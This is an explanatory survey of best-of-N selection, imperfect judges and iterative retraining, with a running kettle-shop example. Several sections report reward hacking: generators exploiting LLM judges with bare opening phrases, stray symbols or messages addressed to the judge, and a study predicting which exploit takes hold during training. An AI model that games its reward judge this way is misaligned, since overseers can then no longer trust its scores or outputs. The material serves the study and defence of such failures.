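An engineer with labels for a large batch of answers could also plot the whole curve using the subset method from OpenAI's post and read off the peak. HedgeTune assumes a single peak, so in the example with four quality levels its search could stop at the first peak, near N = 2, or even at the low point near N = 8. The paper notes that its single-peak guarantee does not apply to soft best-of-N and that simple estimates become numerically unstable there. For judges trained on preference data without access to the true score, it recommends an ordinary search over settings, which still requires some way to compare the winners.

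### Average quality or win rate

Huang and colleagues, in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that best-of-N is in general not a good way to use an imperfect judge, even with the best possible N. They proposed a more pessimistic rule that avoids straying too far from the generator's distribution. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favorable verdict. The two papers, which share Adam Block as an author, start from different assumptions, so their results do not contradict each other.

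| | Huang and colleagues (2025) | The 2026 analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | High average true quality | High win rate against a fresh draw from the generator |
| Judge's error | Average squared gap between judge score and true quality | Share of answer pairs that the judge puts in the wrong order |
| Distance from the generator to a better model | χ²-divergence, which averages the squared difference between the probability ratio and 1 | The part of the better model's probability that exceeds M times the generator's |
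| Best-of-N with a well-chosen N | Suboptimal in general | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |
| Proposed alternative | A χ² penalty, applied through rejection sampling | A random pick from the top 1/M of the pool |

Both analyses measure the judge's error on ordinary answers from the generator. They differ mainly in how much a rare but very large mistake counts. Suppose one winning reply in a thousand tells the customer to put the kettle's electric base in the dishwasher. This could considerably lower the average true quality if the shop scores that reply low enough. In a win rate, it counts as one lost comparison, the same as losing to a slightly clearer reply. According to Sriraman and Block, earlier proofs against best-of-N depend on rare answers with extreme true quality, which barely affect the win rate.

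They argue for win rate partly because most reward models learn from comparisons, which show which answer is better but not by how much. Multiplying every judge score by ten would change the squared error but not the winner. This argument is good when people's preferences are the only evidence of quality, but weaker when some mistakes are known to be much worse than others, as in the dishwasher case. If every answer is simply right or wrong, average quality and win rate are equivalent, and both papers find that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal.

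The win-rate result compares best-of-N with a better model whose answers it tries to match. Let ε be the share of ordinary pairs that the judge misorders, and let E(M) be the sum, over all answers, of the better model's probability minus M times the generator's, counting only positive differences. Up to a constant factor, best-of-N's shortfall in win rate is at most

N·ε·log(1/ε) + E(N/log(1/ε)).

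The first term is the possible damage from reward hacking, which grows with N because best-of-N can make any answer up to N times as common. The second term is the loss from drawing too few answers to find good ones, which shrinks as N grows. The best N balances the two. Sriraman and Block also prove that any rule that only samples and scores answers has a shortfall of at least roughly the smallest value of M·ε + E(M) on some problem, so no such rule can do much better in the worst case.

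The guarantee is too loose to help choose N with a real judge. If the judge misorders 20% of pairs, the first term passes 1, the largest possible shortfall in win rate, at N = 4. If it misorders only one pair in a thousand, the first term is still 0.44 at N = 64. These figures leave out the unknown constant. "Optimal" here means that no other rule has a much better worst-case guarantee, so an optimal rule can still select bad answers.

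The guarantee also weakens when the comparison answers come from a different model, as in some benchmarks that measure how often a model's answers beat those of a strong reference model. The first term is then multiplied by L, the largest ratio between the reference model's probability of an answer and the generator's. For long answers, L could be enormous. Sriraman and Block raise the same doubt about a similar limit on probability ratios in the earlier paper.

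### A variant with a guarantee against large N

Sriraman and Block's alternative draws N answers, ranks them by judge score and picks one at random from the top N/M, rounded up. With M = 16 and N = 1,024, it chooses among the top 64. Its shortfall is at most about E(M) + M·ε + 1/N. Since N appears only in the last term, drawing more answers no longer weakens the guarantee.

They describe this variant as provably free of reward hacking, but its winners can still contain exploits. In the kettle example, invented page numbers make up 0.5% of all replies and would make up 8% of the top sixteenth. Their share of winners would therefore stay at about 8% however many replies the shop drew, close to the 7.7% for best-of-16. The variant removes the danger of choosing too large an N, but the engineer still has to choose M, which again requires evidence about true quality. Sriraman and Block expect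 ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual choice when nobody needs a guarantee for large N.

They also construct cases in which the χ² rule's shortfall in win rate is arbitrarily many times larger than their variant's. Their own method raises the reverse concern, because they show that even when the share of misordered pairs is small, the loss in average quality may not be. They say that in the earlier paper's experiments, ordinary best-of-N with a well-chosen N mostly did better than the χ² rule, either in quality or in the number of draws needed.

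### The caution penalty

The rules so far treat all answers with the same judge score alike. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, try to identify which individual scores deserve less trust. They assume a judge is most reliable on the kind of answer it usually receives, and lower the scores of answers that look unusual. Some outlier detectors use a similar idea during training.

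The method adapts a technique from reinforcement learning called curiosity. A curious agent gets a bonus for reaching situations in which a small network predicts badly, since bad predictions suggest that the situation is new. Yu and colleagues turn the bonus into a penalty, which they call caution:

1. Freeze the judge and take the internal activations that one of its layers produces for a prompt and answer.
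2. Train a smaller network to predict those activations on ordinary answers from the generator. This requires prompts, but no quality labels.
3. For each new candidate, measure the squared distance between the predicted and actual activations.
4. Subtract λ times that distance from the judge score, and select the candidate with the highest result.

The generator was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the main judge was a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on answers to training questions from GSM8K, which contains grade-school maths problems. They then tested it, with N up to 512, on new GSM8K questions, the harder maths problems of MATH-500, and the varied reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. Each cell in the table shows the percentage accuracy at the method's best N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

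| Task | Judge alone | Penalty alone | Judge and penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 81.3 → 80.3 | 82.6 → 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 12.3 → 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 22.9 → 22.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

The penalty reduced the damage at large N. On GSM8K at N = 512, selecting by the combined score was 9.6 percentage points more accurate than selecting by the judge alone. If each method uses its best N, the difference is 3.3 points. The paper's headline gains of 4.2% and 15.5% are relative, and the second compares the combined score's peak with the judge's result at N = 512. Accuracy on GSM8K falls 1.5 points from its peak in the paper's results, although the paper describes it as rising steadily with N.

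On the other two tasks, the penalty worked best without the judge. This is a good result for the penalty, but it also reflects how bad the judge was. On BIG-Bench Hard, the answers the judge scored highest were right only 1.7% of the time at N = 512. The penalty might add less to a better judge.

Larger predictors reproduced the judge's activations more accurately but led to worse selection, probably because they also predicted unfamiliar answers well. Predicting a random network's activations instead of the judge's, as an older version of the curiosity method does, worked much less well. In a separate comparison on GSM8K, accuracy at N = 512 was 71.2% with no penalty, 72.5% with a penalty weight of 0.2 and 81.0% with a weight of 0.8. The best weight differs between tasks, so choosing it still requires some labelled answers.

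### When a good answer looks unusual

The penalty measures how unfamiliar an answer is, not how likely it is to be wrong. A good answer loses to a more familiar one if its lead in judge score is smaller than λ times its extra penalty. Suppose most of the kettle shop's lids are steel, but one customer has a lid with a bamboo handle. The only reply that mentions the handle and recommends washing by hand could lose to a familiar reply that says the lid is dishwasher-safe. This is less of a problem when the question itself is unusual, because all the replies may get similar penalties and the ranking may hardly change.

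The penalty is riskier on difficult prompts, because when the generator usually gets a question wrong, the right answer may be an unusual one. The results on MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard are some evidence against this, since familiar answers did better there than the answers the judge scored highest. But overall accuracy does not measure how many correct, unusual answers the penalty rejected.

The paper's two examples suggest that the penalty partly rewards the expected format. The prompt included an instruction to give the final number after a special marker. For one question, the penalty moved a long, wrong solution without the marker from first out of 1,000 in the judge's ranking to 996th. For another, it moved a short, correct solution with the marker from 976th to first. If the checker gave credit only to answers in the right format, some of the gain in accuracy would come from following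 the format rather than from better reasoning. A correct solution in an unexpected format would have the same problem as the bamboo reply.

Yu and colleagues prove that caution beats best-of-N in a simplified model where answers are points drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. True quality in the model depends only on features that the judge scores correctly, and all of the judge's errors come from unfamiliar features, so being unusual never makes an answer better. The proof explains why a penalty helps when unfamiliarity is only a source of error, but it does not show how often that is the case.

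The penalty could also miss exploits that the generator produces regularly. If one ordinary reply in 200 invents a page number, a training set of 10,000 replies would contain about 50 examples. The predictor might learn to fit these examples, which would make the penalty small.

Caution favors the generator's usual style, so it may make the selected answers both better and more alike. A monitor that treats falling diversity as evidence of reward hacking could then raise a false alarm.

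### Choosing actions for a robot

Best-of-N can also select robot actions. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the apple on the plate", and outputs commands for a robot. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) drew up to 75 short command sequences from such a model, executed the highest-scoring one for five control steps, and then drew again. One attempt at a task could involve up to 40 of these rounds, all in simulation.

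The judge was a physics simulator that predicted the outcome of each candidate and scored its safety and its progress on the task, with equal weights. Safety meant obeying rules about grasping and about avoiding obstacles and simulated human hands. Khattar and colleagues introduced three kinds of error into the simulator, one at a time. They added noise with a standard deviation of 10 cm to the predicted positions of objects, made the simulated arm respond too weakly to commands, or made it respond too strongly. The intact simulator then scored the selected actions again, which gave a measure of true quality without a second learned model. They ran ten attempts at each of 60 test cases.

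On average across all cases, more candidates still helped, but an imperfect judge removed much of the benefit. The table gives the share of attempts in which the robot finished the task without breaking a rule and the share in which it broke at least one.

| Judge | N | Safe completion | Rule violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (single draw) | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Intact simulator | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
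| Faulty simulators, pooled | 75 | 47.0% | 9.1% |

Some tasks went much worse at large N. When the simulated arm responded too strongly, safe completion on the hardest group of human-safety tasks fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. With noisy positions, safe completion of a task handing over a can of soda fell from 50% at N = 5 to 10% at N = 75. Khattar and colleagues chose these examples after seeing the results, and the soda task had only ten attempts at each N. When they increased the number of attempts per case to 18, safe completion in the human-safety group still fell, from 77% to 64%. But the judge's average score also fell in that group, so the drop in safe completion alone does not establish reward hacking.

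Hacking was clearer in a task that involved placing a frying pan. As N grew from 5 to 75, the judge's average score for the selected actions rose from 0.119 to 0.196, while the intact simulator's score for the same actions fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never completed the task at any N, although it succeeded every time when the intact simulator was the judge.

Larger pools also contained more unsafe actions that the judge predicted to be safe. Khattar and colleagues applied a stricter rule to saved decisions with noisy positions, first discarding every action that the judge predicted to be unsafe. The number of unsafe selections still rose from 95 at N = 5 to 161 at N = 75. A filter based only on the judge's predictions cannot remove these actions, because the judge predicted that they were safe.

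This helps explain why soft selection brought only a modest improvement. Khattar and colleagues tried four levels of softness at N = 75 on all 60 cases. The table lists one of the better settings for each kind of error.

| Error in the judge | Safe completion: best-of-75 → soft | Rule violations: best-of-75 → soft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noisy positions | 44.5% → 45.8% | 9.8% → 8.2% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% → 53.0% | 7.8% → 5.2% |
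| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% → 52.2% | 9.5% → 7.2% |

Each figure comes from 600 attempts, so a difference in safe completion has a standard error of nearly three percentage points if we treat the attempts as independent. The gains of around four points are plausible but uncertain, especially since these settings are the better ones out of four. Very soft selection lost most of the benefit of having a judge, and no setting was best for both safety and completion under every error.

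Soft selection also reached 53.0% and 52.2% with the two faulty arm simulators, slightly better than the 49.8% that best-of-75 reached with the intact one. If this difference is real, the scoring rule is probably imperfect too. It looks only five steps ahead, and the action with the best immediate score is not necessarily the best way to finish the task.

Khattar and colleagues also tried fitting new weights for the safety and progress scores, using the intact simulator's scores as labels. In the human-safety group where large N had done harm, soft selection achieved 86% safe completion at N = 75 with the new weights, compared with 68% with the original weights. The new weights did not help with other errors. When the arm responded too weakly, they lowered safe completion from 54.2% to 48.8% on the cases held out from fitting. With noisy positions, the fitting procedure set the weight on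 safety to zero, and violations rose from 8.5% to 9.2%.

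## Training on what the judge approved

The selection rules described so far leave the generator unchanged, but training it on the winners changes it. This training is useful because the generator can then match the winners' quality more closely with a single draw. But the generator also learns whatever the judge overrates, so the next candidate pool contains more of it.

### Small selections add up

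Suppose the kettle shop picks the best of four replies to each email, retrains the generator until it writes replies in the same proportions as the winners, and repeats. If a share u of the original generator's replies score no higher than a given reply, then a first-round winner scores no higher than that reply with probability u⁴. After retraining, a single draw has that same probability, so for a second-round winner the probability is (u⁴)⁴, or u¹⁶. Two rounds of best-of-4 therefore have the same effect as one round of best-of-16, and five rounds have the same effect as best-of-1,024. Over the five rounds, the share of replies with invented page numbers rises from 0.5% to 2%, 8%, 27%, 72% and 99%.

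The shop never draws more than four candidates, so its N looks safe. KL divergence also looks safe if the shop measures it from the previous round's generator, because it never exceeds 0.64 nats. But the divergence from the original generator approaches 5.9 nats by the fifth round.

Statistics on the candidate pool can now show the narrowing, but only as late as the winners' statistics did in the earlier table. The effective number of types is not clearly below its starting value until the fifth round's pool, when 72% of the replies are already exploits.

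### Why the scores converge

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) studied this loop mathematically in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. They had in mind image generators such as Midjourney, which offers a user four pictures and enlarges the one the user picks. The JourneyDB dataset collects the enlarged pictures, and later models may train on them.

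Their selection rule is the lottery of soft best-of-N with λ = 1, so a candidate with score r wins with probability proportional to e^r. The proof also assumes that

- the scoring rule stays the same in every round,
- scores have an upper limit, and the original generator sometimes produces answers as close to that limit as one likes,
- retraining is perfect, so that the new generator's distribution is exactly the distribution of the winners.

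Write w for e^r, and W for the largest value that w can take. The proof then has four steps.

1. In any one pool, the winner's expected w is Σw²/Σw, while the average candidate has Σw/N. The first exceeds the second by the sum of (wᵢ − wⱼ)² over all pairs of candidates, divided by N·Σw. This is zero only if every candidate has the same score.
2. Since Σw is at most N·W, averaging over pools shows that each round raises the generator's average w by at least (1 − 1/N)·Var(w)/W.
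3. The average can never exceed W, so all the rises together have a finite total. The variances of all the rounds must then have a finite total as well, which is possible only if the variance shrinks to zero.
4. Selection never makes answers near the top score less common. If the average stayed below the top, these answers would keep the variance above zero, so the average must converge to the top score.

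Because of the second step, a generator improves quickly when its answers differ a lot in score and more slowly as the scores become more alike.

For large pools, each round multiplies an answer's probability by e^r and rescales, so t rounds multiply the original probability by e^(tr) before rescaling. A single round of soft best-of-N with λ = t approximates the same distribution. Repeatedly retraining on the results of soft selection therefore favors high-scoring answers more and more strongly. In the earlier example, a lottery with λ = 10 limited the kettle shop's exploit to about 5% of winners. If the shop retrained on those winners and kept scoring replies on the original percentile scale, the exploit's share would be 39% after ten rounds and 92% after fifty.

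### Equal scores do not mean identical answers

In the theorem, the variance of the score vanishes, which does not imply that the generator repeats itself. Ferbach and colleagues also show that if the generator starts with a positive probability of getting the top score, its final distribution is the original one restricted to answers with that score. An answer's chance of winning depends only on its score, so two answers with equal scores keep their relative frequencies in every round.

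How much variety remains therefore depends on how many different answers share the top score. If the kettle shop's judge gives the same top mark to every reply with a page number, eventually every reply will have one, but the greetings, advice and page numbers will vary as much as they did among such replies at the start. A statistic that counts distinct word sequences might barely change. If the judge gives one particular reply a slightly higher mark than all the others, that reply will eventually replace them.

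One of the paper's experiments uses this difference. The generator learned to produce points from eight clusters, and the reward fell with distance from the center of one cluster. Ferbach and colleagues made the reward flat within a certain radius of that center, because otherwise the output would have shrunk to a single point.

Real training gives less protection. A finite sample of winners can miss some top-scored answers by chance, and a generator that never sees them may stop producing them. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that if the objective is only to maximize reward, putting all the probability on one of several equally good answers is also optimal. It adds that training on fresh outputs makes collapse more likely, because the training data narrows along with the generator.

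Ferbach and colleagues also retrained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. In each round, the generator produced 50,000 images, and selection kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's estimated probability that an image showed an airplane, the generator produced almost only airplanes after ten rounds. A second experiment rewarded the classifier's confidence in whichever class it thought most likely. This reward names no class, but the mix of classes still became steadily more uneven because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. A developer might not notice such a preference in a judge until retraining had amplified it.

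### Mixing in the original data

A common remedy is to train on a mixture of winners and unselected data. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023) shows that retraining a model on a mixture of real data and its own unselected outputs is stable if the initial model is good enough and the mixture contains enough real data. With selection, retraining on the mixture has a new fixed point with a higher average score.

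Let s be the share of winners in the training data. A lottery among N candidates can make an answer at most N times as common, and so can ordinary best-of-N. If an answer is currently M times as common as in the reference data, the next round can make it at most (1 − s) + s·N·M times as common. When s is below 1/N, this can never push the ratio above

(1 − s)/(1 − sN),

and the KL divergence from the reference data stays below the logarithm of that number. When s is 1/N or more, the argument gives no limit at all.

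Suppose the kettle shop mixes best-of-16 winners with replies from its original generator. If winners make up 5% of the mixture, invented page numbers settle at 1.6% of all replies, roughly three times their original share. If winners make up half, the share settles at about 50%, because nearly every winner then contains an invented page number. For best-of-64, the guarantee requires winners to make up less than 1.6% of the training data, which would leave little reason to retrain on them.

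In the CIFAR-10 experiment with classifier confidence, one third of the training data were winners and the rest was real. The classes stayed roughly equal while the average reward rose and then levelled off. At that share the theorem's guarantee covers only N = 2, so real data can help well beyond the guaranteed range. It may still fail if an attacker manipulates the selection, since *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that a limited amount of real data did not protect a CIFAR-10 model in that case.

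### Alternating between judges

In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) change the selection instead of the data. For each choice, they randomly pick one of two reward functions, the first with probability q. If the two rewards favor clearly separate kinds of answer, and all other answers become less likely in each round, the generator ends up producing a mixture of the two kinds. The share of the first kind approaches q as the rewards become more distinct, so the variance of each reward stays above zero.

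The CIFAR-10 experiment was repeated with rewards for different classes. The last column converts the measured entropy of the classes in the output into an effective number of classes.

| Selection | Entropy (nats) | Effective number of classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One reward | 0.032 | 1.03 |
| Two rewards, used 30% and 70% of the time | 0.036 | 1.04 |
| Two rewards, used 40% and 60% of the time | 0.791 | 2.2 |
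| Two rewards, used equally | 1.098 | 3.0 |
| Five rewards, used equally | 1.687 | 5.4 |

More rewards clearly preserved more classes, but the theory does not describe these results well. A generator that gave 30% of its output to one class and 70% to another would have an entropy of 0.61. The measured entropy was 0.036, so almost all the output was in one class, as if the less frequent reward had not been there. When the rewards were used equally, the effective number of classes was 3.0, whereas two surviving classes would give 2.0, so the generator had probably not finished converging.

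This remedy works against reward hacking only if the judges make different mistakes. If the kettle shop alternated between two judges that both overrate page numbers, the result would be the same as with one judge. If only one of them made the mistake and the shop used both equally, the theory suggests that about half of the replies would come to cite invented pages. The output would then look reasonably diverse even though about half of it was wrong.

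### A generator that stopped answering questions

The theory does not establish how far an actual language model will go. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered an extreme case by accident, described in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They were using reinforcement learning to train a generator with 7 billion parameters on 30,000 questions. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was about ten times larger. It received the question, the generator's response and a reference answer, and its verdict on whether the response was correct served as the reward.

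During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply despite a small penalty on it. Zhao and colleagues then gave the trained model 5,000 new questions. It answered 94.26% of them with the same short phrase, the kind that introduces a solution, and nothing else. Twelve similar openings made up nearly all of the rest. The judge marked about 90% of these responses correct.

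If we treat each phrase as a type, the effective number of types is about 1.4 across 5,000 different questions. Almost any diversity statistic, a plot of response length, or a glance at the output would reveal this. This exploit is much easier to detect than one that leaves the rest of the answer intact, such as an invented page number in an otherwise normal email.

Zhao and colleagues then tested other judges with ten responses that contained no answer, only an introductory phrase, punctuation or a blank space. They used five sets of questions, ranging from grade-school maths to general knowledge. A *false positive* is a verdict of "correct" on one of these responses. The table also gives each judge's agreement with human labels on 500 ordinary answers, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

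| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for any response and question set | Agreement with humans (kappa) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Master-RM-7B (retrained) | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

The judge from the collapsed run agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did. Training changed which answers the judge had to grade, so testing it on ordinary answers, which rarely consist of only an introduction, would not have revealed the problem.

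Two precautions gave mixed results. Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the average false-positive rate of Qwen2.5-72B to 50.9%, but raised that of Qwen2.5-7B to 40.4%. Removing the question from the judge's prompt cut the larger model's rate from 87.6% to zero on grade-school maths problems, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on one set of general reasoning questions. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges sometimes solve the question themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the response they are supposed to grade.

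The last row of the table shows the repair. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, cut each one off after its first sentence, labelled the fragments as incorrect, and added them to a judge's 160,000 training examples. The new judge rejected almost all of the ten responses, none of which had appeared in its training data. This is strong evidence that developers can easily fix a known kind of exploit. It doesn't show which exploits a generator would learn next if trained against the repaired judge.

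### Predicting which exploit comes first

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict this before training. They reasoned that training can reinforce an exploit only if the generator writes it and the judge accepts it. They multiplied the rates at which these two things happen by the number of responses in a training step to get the exploit's *exposure*, the expected number of rewarded exploits per step at the start of training.

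The study covered 14 families of exploits, ranging from stray symbols and gibberish to bare claims of correctness and instructions addressed to the judge. The generator was a 1.5-billion-parameter model working on maths problems with whole-number answers. In each of 300 training steps, it wrote eight responses to each of 32 problems. The training method, GRPO, compares each response's reward with the average for the eight responses to the same problem. The judge's verdict was the only reward. A rule-based checker, not used in training, recorded which answers were correct.

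Every ten steps, the generator answered 100 test problems twice. The *exploitation rate* of a family is the share of these 200 answers that belong to the family, are wrong, and pass the judge. Lyu and colleagues counted an onset when the rate was at least 5 percentage points above its starting value at two consecutive evaluations, and dated it to the first. Measuring from the starting value keeps the judge's initial errors from counting as hacking, and requiring two evaluations filters out brief spikes.

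Only 19 of the untrained generator's 174,760 responses used any of these exploits, too few for the method to work with. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted them before the main training by fine-tuning the generator on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with about a quarter replaced by exploits. Each family of exploits made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and these shares rotated across three starting models so that every family had each share once.

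The 36 main runs covered seven judges, and 12 of the runs had an onset. In all 12, the first exploit to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. Two further sets of runs tested predictions the researchers had recorded in advance. Four *masked* runs used a rule that rejected one family, to imitate a developer patching the judge. Six *low-share* runs planted only two families, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and pitted the exploit written more often against the one accepted more often.

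| Prediction based on | Main runs (12 with an onset) | Masked runs (4) | Low-share runs (6) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exposure | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| How often the judge accepts the exploit | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| How often the generator writes it | 2 | 2 | 4 |

In one low-share run, for example, the generator wrote the first exploit in 2.1% of its responses and the judge accepted it on 61% of problems, which gives an exposure of 3.3. The judge accepted the second exploit more often, on 90% of problems, but the generator wrote it in only 0.6% of its responses, so its exposure was 1.35. The first exploit took hold at step 60. Lyu and colleagues had predicted step 82, with a range of 44 to 153.

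The 12 successes in the main runs come from only three starting models, so they are not fully independent. Exposure has a smaller advantage at the easier task of separating families that took hold from those that didn't. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, exposure ranked a family that took hold above one that didn't 97.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the judge's acceptance rate alone. The low-share runs are better evidence that both factors matter, because each had its own starting model.

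A judge's overall accuracy did not show whether it would be exploited. One judge was right on 97.9% of ordinary answers, and the model it was built from was right on 93.3%. With the same starting generators and hard problems, the more accurate judge was exploited in all three runs and the other in one. Newer judges in the study had fewer of these weaknesses, but some still had them. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, rejected almost everything except a single stray symbol, which it accepted on 85% of problems.

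Every onset came on a problem that the generator usually got wrong. When most responses in a group fail, an accepted exploit scores far above the group average, so training reinforces it strongly. On easy problems most of the group succeeds, and the same exploit gets about 2.6 times less reinforcement. The earlier finding was that a judge's passes contain more errors on hard prompts, and in this setup training also reinforces those errors more strongly.

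### One exploit at a time

Of the 22 main, masked and low-share runs that had an onset, 16 had no second exploit take hold within the 300 steps. In each of the other six, a second exploit took hold that the judge accepted more often than the first.

The group comparison in GRPO explains this pattern. At the start, each exploit competes mainly with honest attempts, so the exploit that collects rewards fastest spreads first. Once it fills most of each group, the group average is close to that exploit's acceptance rate. Another exploit can then gain only if the judge accepts it more often and the generator still writes it occasionally. This is why two low-share runs with the same judge and pair of exploits ended differently. In one, the better-accepted exploit had its onset 20 steps after the first and later replaced it. In the other, the better-accepted exploit had already disappeared from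 the outputs, and the first exploit stayed.

While one exploit is replacing another in this way, the outputs contain a mixture of both, so a diversity statistic could rise for a while even though hardly any answers are correct. Patching the judge can start the same process. In the two masked runs that blocked the previously dominant exploit, another took hold only 10 and 20 steps later than the first had in the original run.

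The one failed prediction also came from the masked runs. The exploit with the highest remaining exposure had an acceptance rate of 30%, hardly more than the 26% for the starting generator's responses overall, so using it brought almost no advantage. A different exploit won.

### What seeding leaves open

Three control runs without planted exploits had no onset, even though they used the most vulnerable judge. Their starting model was fine-tuned only on correct answers. In a separate check with another vulnerable judge, an unseeded generator produced 5 responses from the 14 exploit families in 76,800 samples, again with no onset. The experiment therefore shows which exploit becomes dominant when several are available, but it gives little evidence of how often a generator would produce one unaided.

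A generator can find an exploit that nobody planted, though, as happened in Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run. Their generator was larger, and its exploit was only the beginning of an ordinary solution, which may be easier to find by chance than a message addressed to the judge. Yuzhen Huang and colleagues, whose list supplied 13 of the 14 families, had also seen a generator exploit one of these judges during training.

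Seeding may also make the runs look more uniform than natural training would. The researchers planted essentially one fixed text for each family except gibberish, which they generated afresh for every problem. An exploit that a generator develops by itself could appear in many wordings, so a count of distinct phrases might miss it. In the runs with a smaller planted share, the onsets also came earlier than the timing formula predicted, at only 62% to 73% of the predicted step.

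A developer can measure exposure only for exploits that someone has already thought of. The kettle shop could sample its generator's replies, count the invented page numbers and check how often the judge rewards them, but only after an employee noticed that page numbers were a problem.

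## What diversity statistics can and cannot show

Unlike exposure, a diversity statistic does not require a list of known exploits. If a judge keeps rewarding one trick, the winners may become more alike, and the statistic could reveal this before anyone notices the trick. But each statistic detects only certain kinds of similarity, and winners can also become more alike because the judge is choosing correctly.

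### Four kinds of comparison

The simplest statistics compare wording. *Distinct n-grams* is the number of different n-word sequences in a set of answers, divided by the total number of such sequences. *Self-BLEU* scores how much of each answer's wording also appears in the others, using BLEU, a measure developed for comparing translations. The *bigram distance* between two answers is the share of their two-word sequences that appear in only one of them.

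*Mean embedding distance* measures how much the answers differ in meaning. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two answers is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their lists, and the statistic is the average distance over all pairs. The *Vendi score* converts the same similarities into an effective number of different answers, which ranges from 1 when all K answers are identical to K when they are unrelated to one another.

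Two answers can differ in all these ways and still solve a problem by the same method. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, count methods directly. They say that two correct solutions to a maths problem follow different approaches if they differ meaningfully in their mathematical tools, in how they set up the problem, or in their viewpoint (coordinates instead of pure geometry, for example). A prompted language model, GPT-5.2, sorts the correct solutions to each problem into clusters. *Coverage* is then the number of clusters one would expect to find among N correct solutions. With M solutions in total, of which cluster i contains nᵢ, it equals

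Σᵢ [1 − C(M − nᵢ, N)/C(M, N)],

where C counts combinations. Suppose 64 solutions fall into clusters of 60, 3 and 1. A random 16 of them always include the largest cluster, include the middle one 58% of the time and the smallest 25% of the time, so coverage is 1.83. The effective number of types would be only 1.3, because it gives rare clusters less weight.

Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, measure predictability instead. If answers are repetitive, a language model that has read some of them should find the next one easy to predict. The method has four steps:

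1. Put the prompt and all n answers into one text, in random order, and run a base model (one trained only to predict text) over it.
2. Add up the model's surprise at the last answer, which is −log₂ of the probability it assigned, and divide by the answer's length in bytes. Averaging over many orders gives aₙ.
3. Score each answer by itself after the prompt. If the average surprise is h bits per byte, the coherence C is 2^(−h).
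4. Multiply C by aₙ.

The coherence term, C, lowers the score of gibberish, which stays hard to predict however much of it the model has read. C averaged 0.42 in the human-written sets that Khoriaty and colleagues scored. With C at 0.42, a set scores 0.42 if its last answer still has a surprisal of 1 bit per byte, and 0.13 if that surprisal is only 0.3 bits per byte.

The correction works only partly. Khoriaty and colleagues constructed sets of ten answers and scored them with a 3-billion-parameter model. Pure noise scored 0.05 and ten versions of the same answer scored 0.09, both low, as they should be. But coherent answers of several kinds scored only 0.19, while scrambled answers of several kinds scored 0.29 and a mixture of coherent and incoherent answers scored 0.41. The coherent sets scored higher than the scrambled ones when the scoring model was the much smaller GPT-2. A rise in this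 score could therefore mean that some answers have become garbled, and scores from different scoring models aren't comparable.

### Tests against human judgements

Khoriaty and colleagues tested their measure on a benchmark that Tevet and Berant published in 2021. Crowd workers wrote five different continuations of a text, then picked one of the five and paraphrased it five times. A good statistic should give the five continuations a higher value than the five paraphrases. The table shows how often each statistic classified a set correctly with the best possible threshold. Guessing would be right half the time.

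| Statistic | Prompt continuations | Story endings | Prompt continuations, balanced for wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding distance (SentBERT) | 89.7% | 86.7% | 85.0% |
| Conditional surprise (C × aₙ) | 84.6% | 71.7% | 78.5% |
| Distinct n-grams | 74.6% | 74.4% | 51.4% |

For the last column, Tevet and Berant chose sets on which distinct n-grams carry no information. The figures for conditional surprise may slightly overstate its performance, because its inventors chose the formula after seeing results on the whole benchmark. The inventors also found that workers tended to paraphrase their most dramatic endings, to which the model gave low probability even without any other answer in its context. Conditional surprise still scored below embeddings when computed with a 30-billion-parameter model.

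This benchmark tests only the coarse distinction between five ideas and one idea in five wordings. Lee and colleagues tested a finer one, using 80 pairs of correct solutions to maths problems. Two annotators, from a group of 17 with engineering-related degrees, judged whether the solutions in each pair used the same approach. The annotators agreed on 80% of the pairs. Agreement was 91% in algebra but 67% in geometry and in counting and probability, so even people with the right background often disagree about what counts as a different method.

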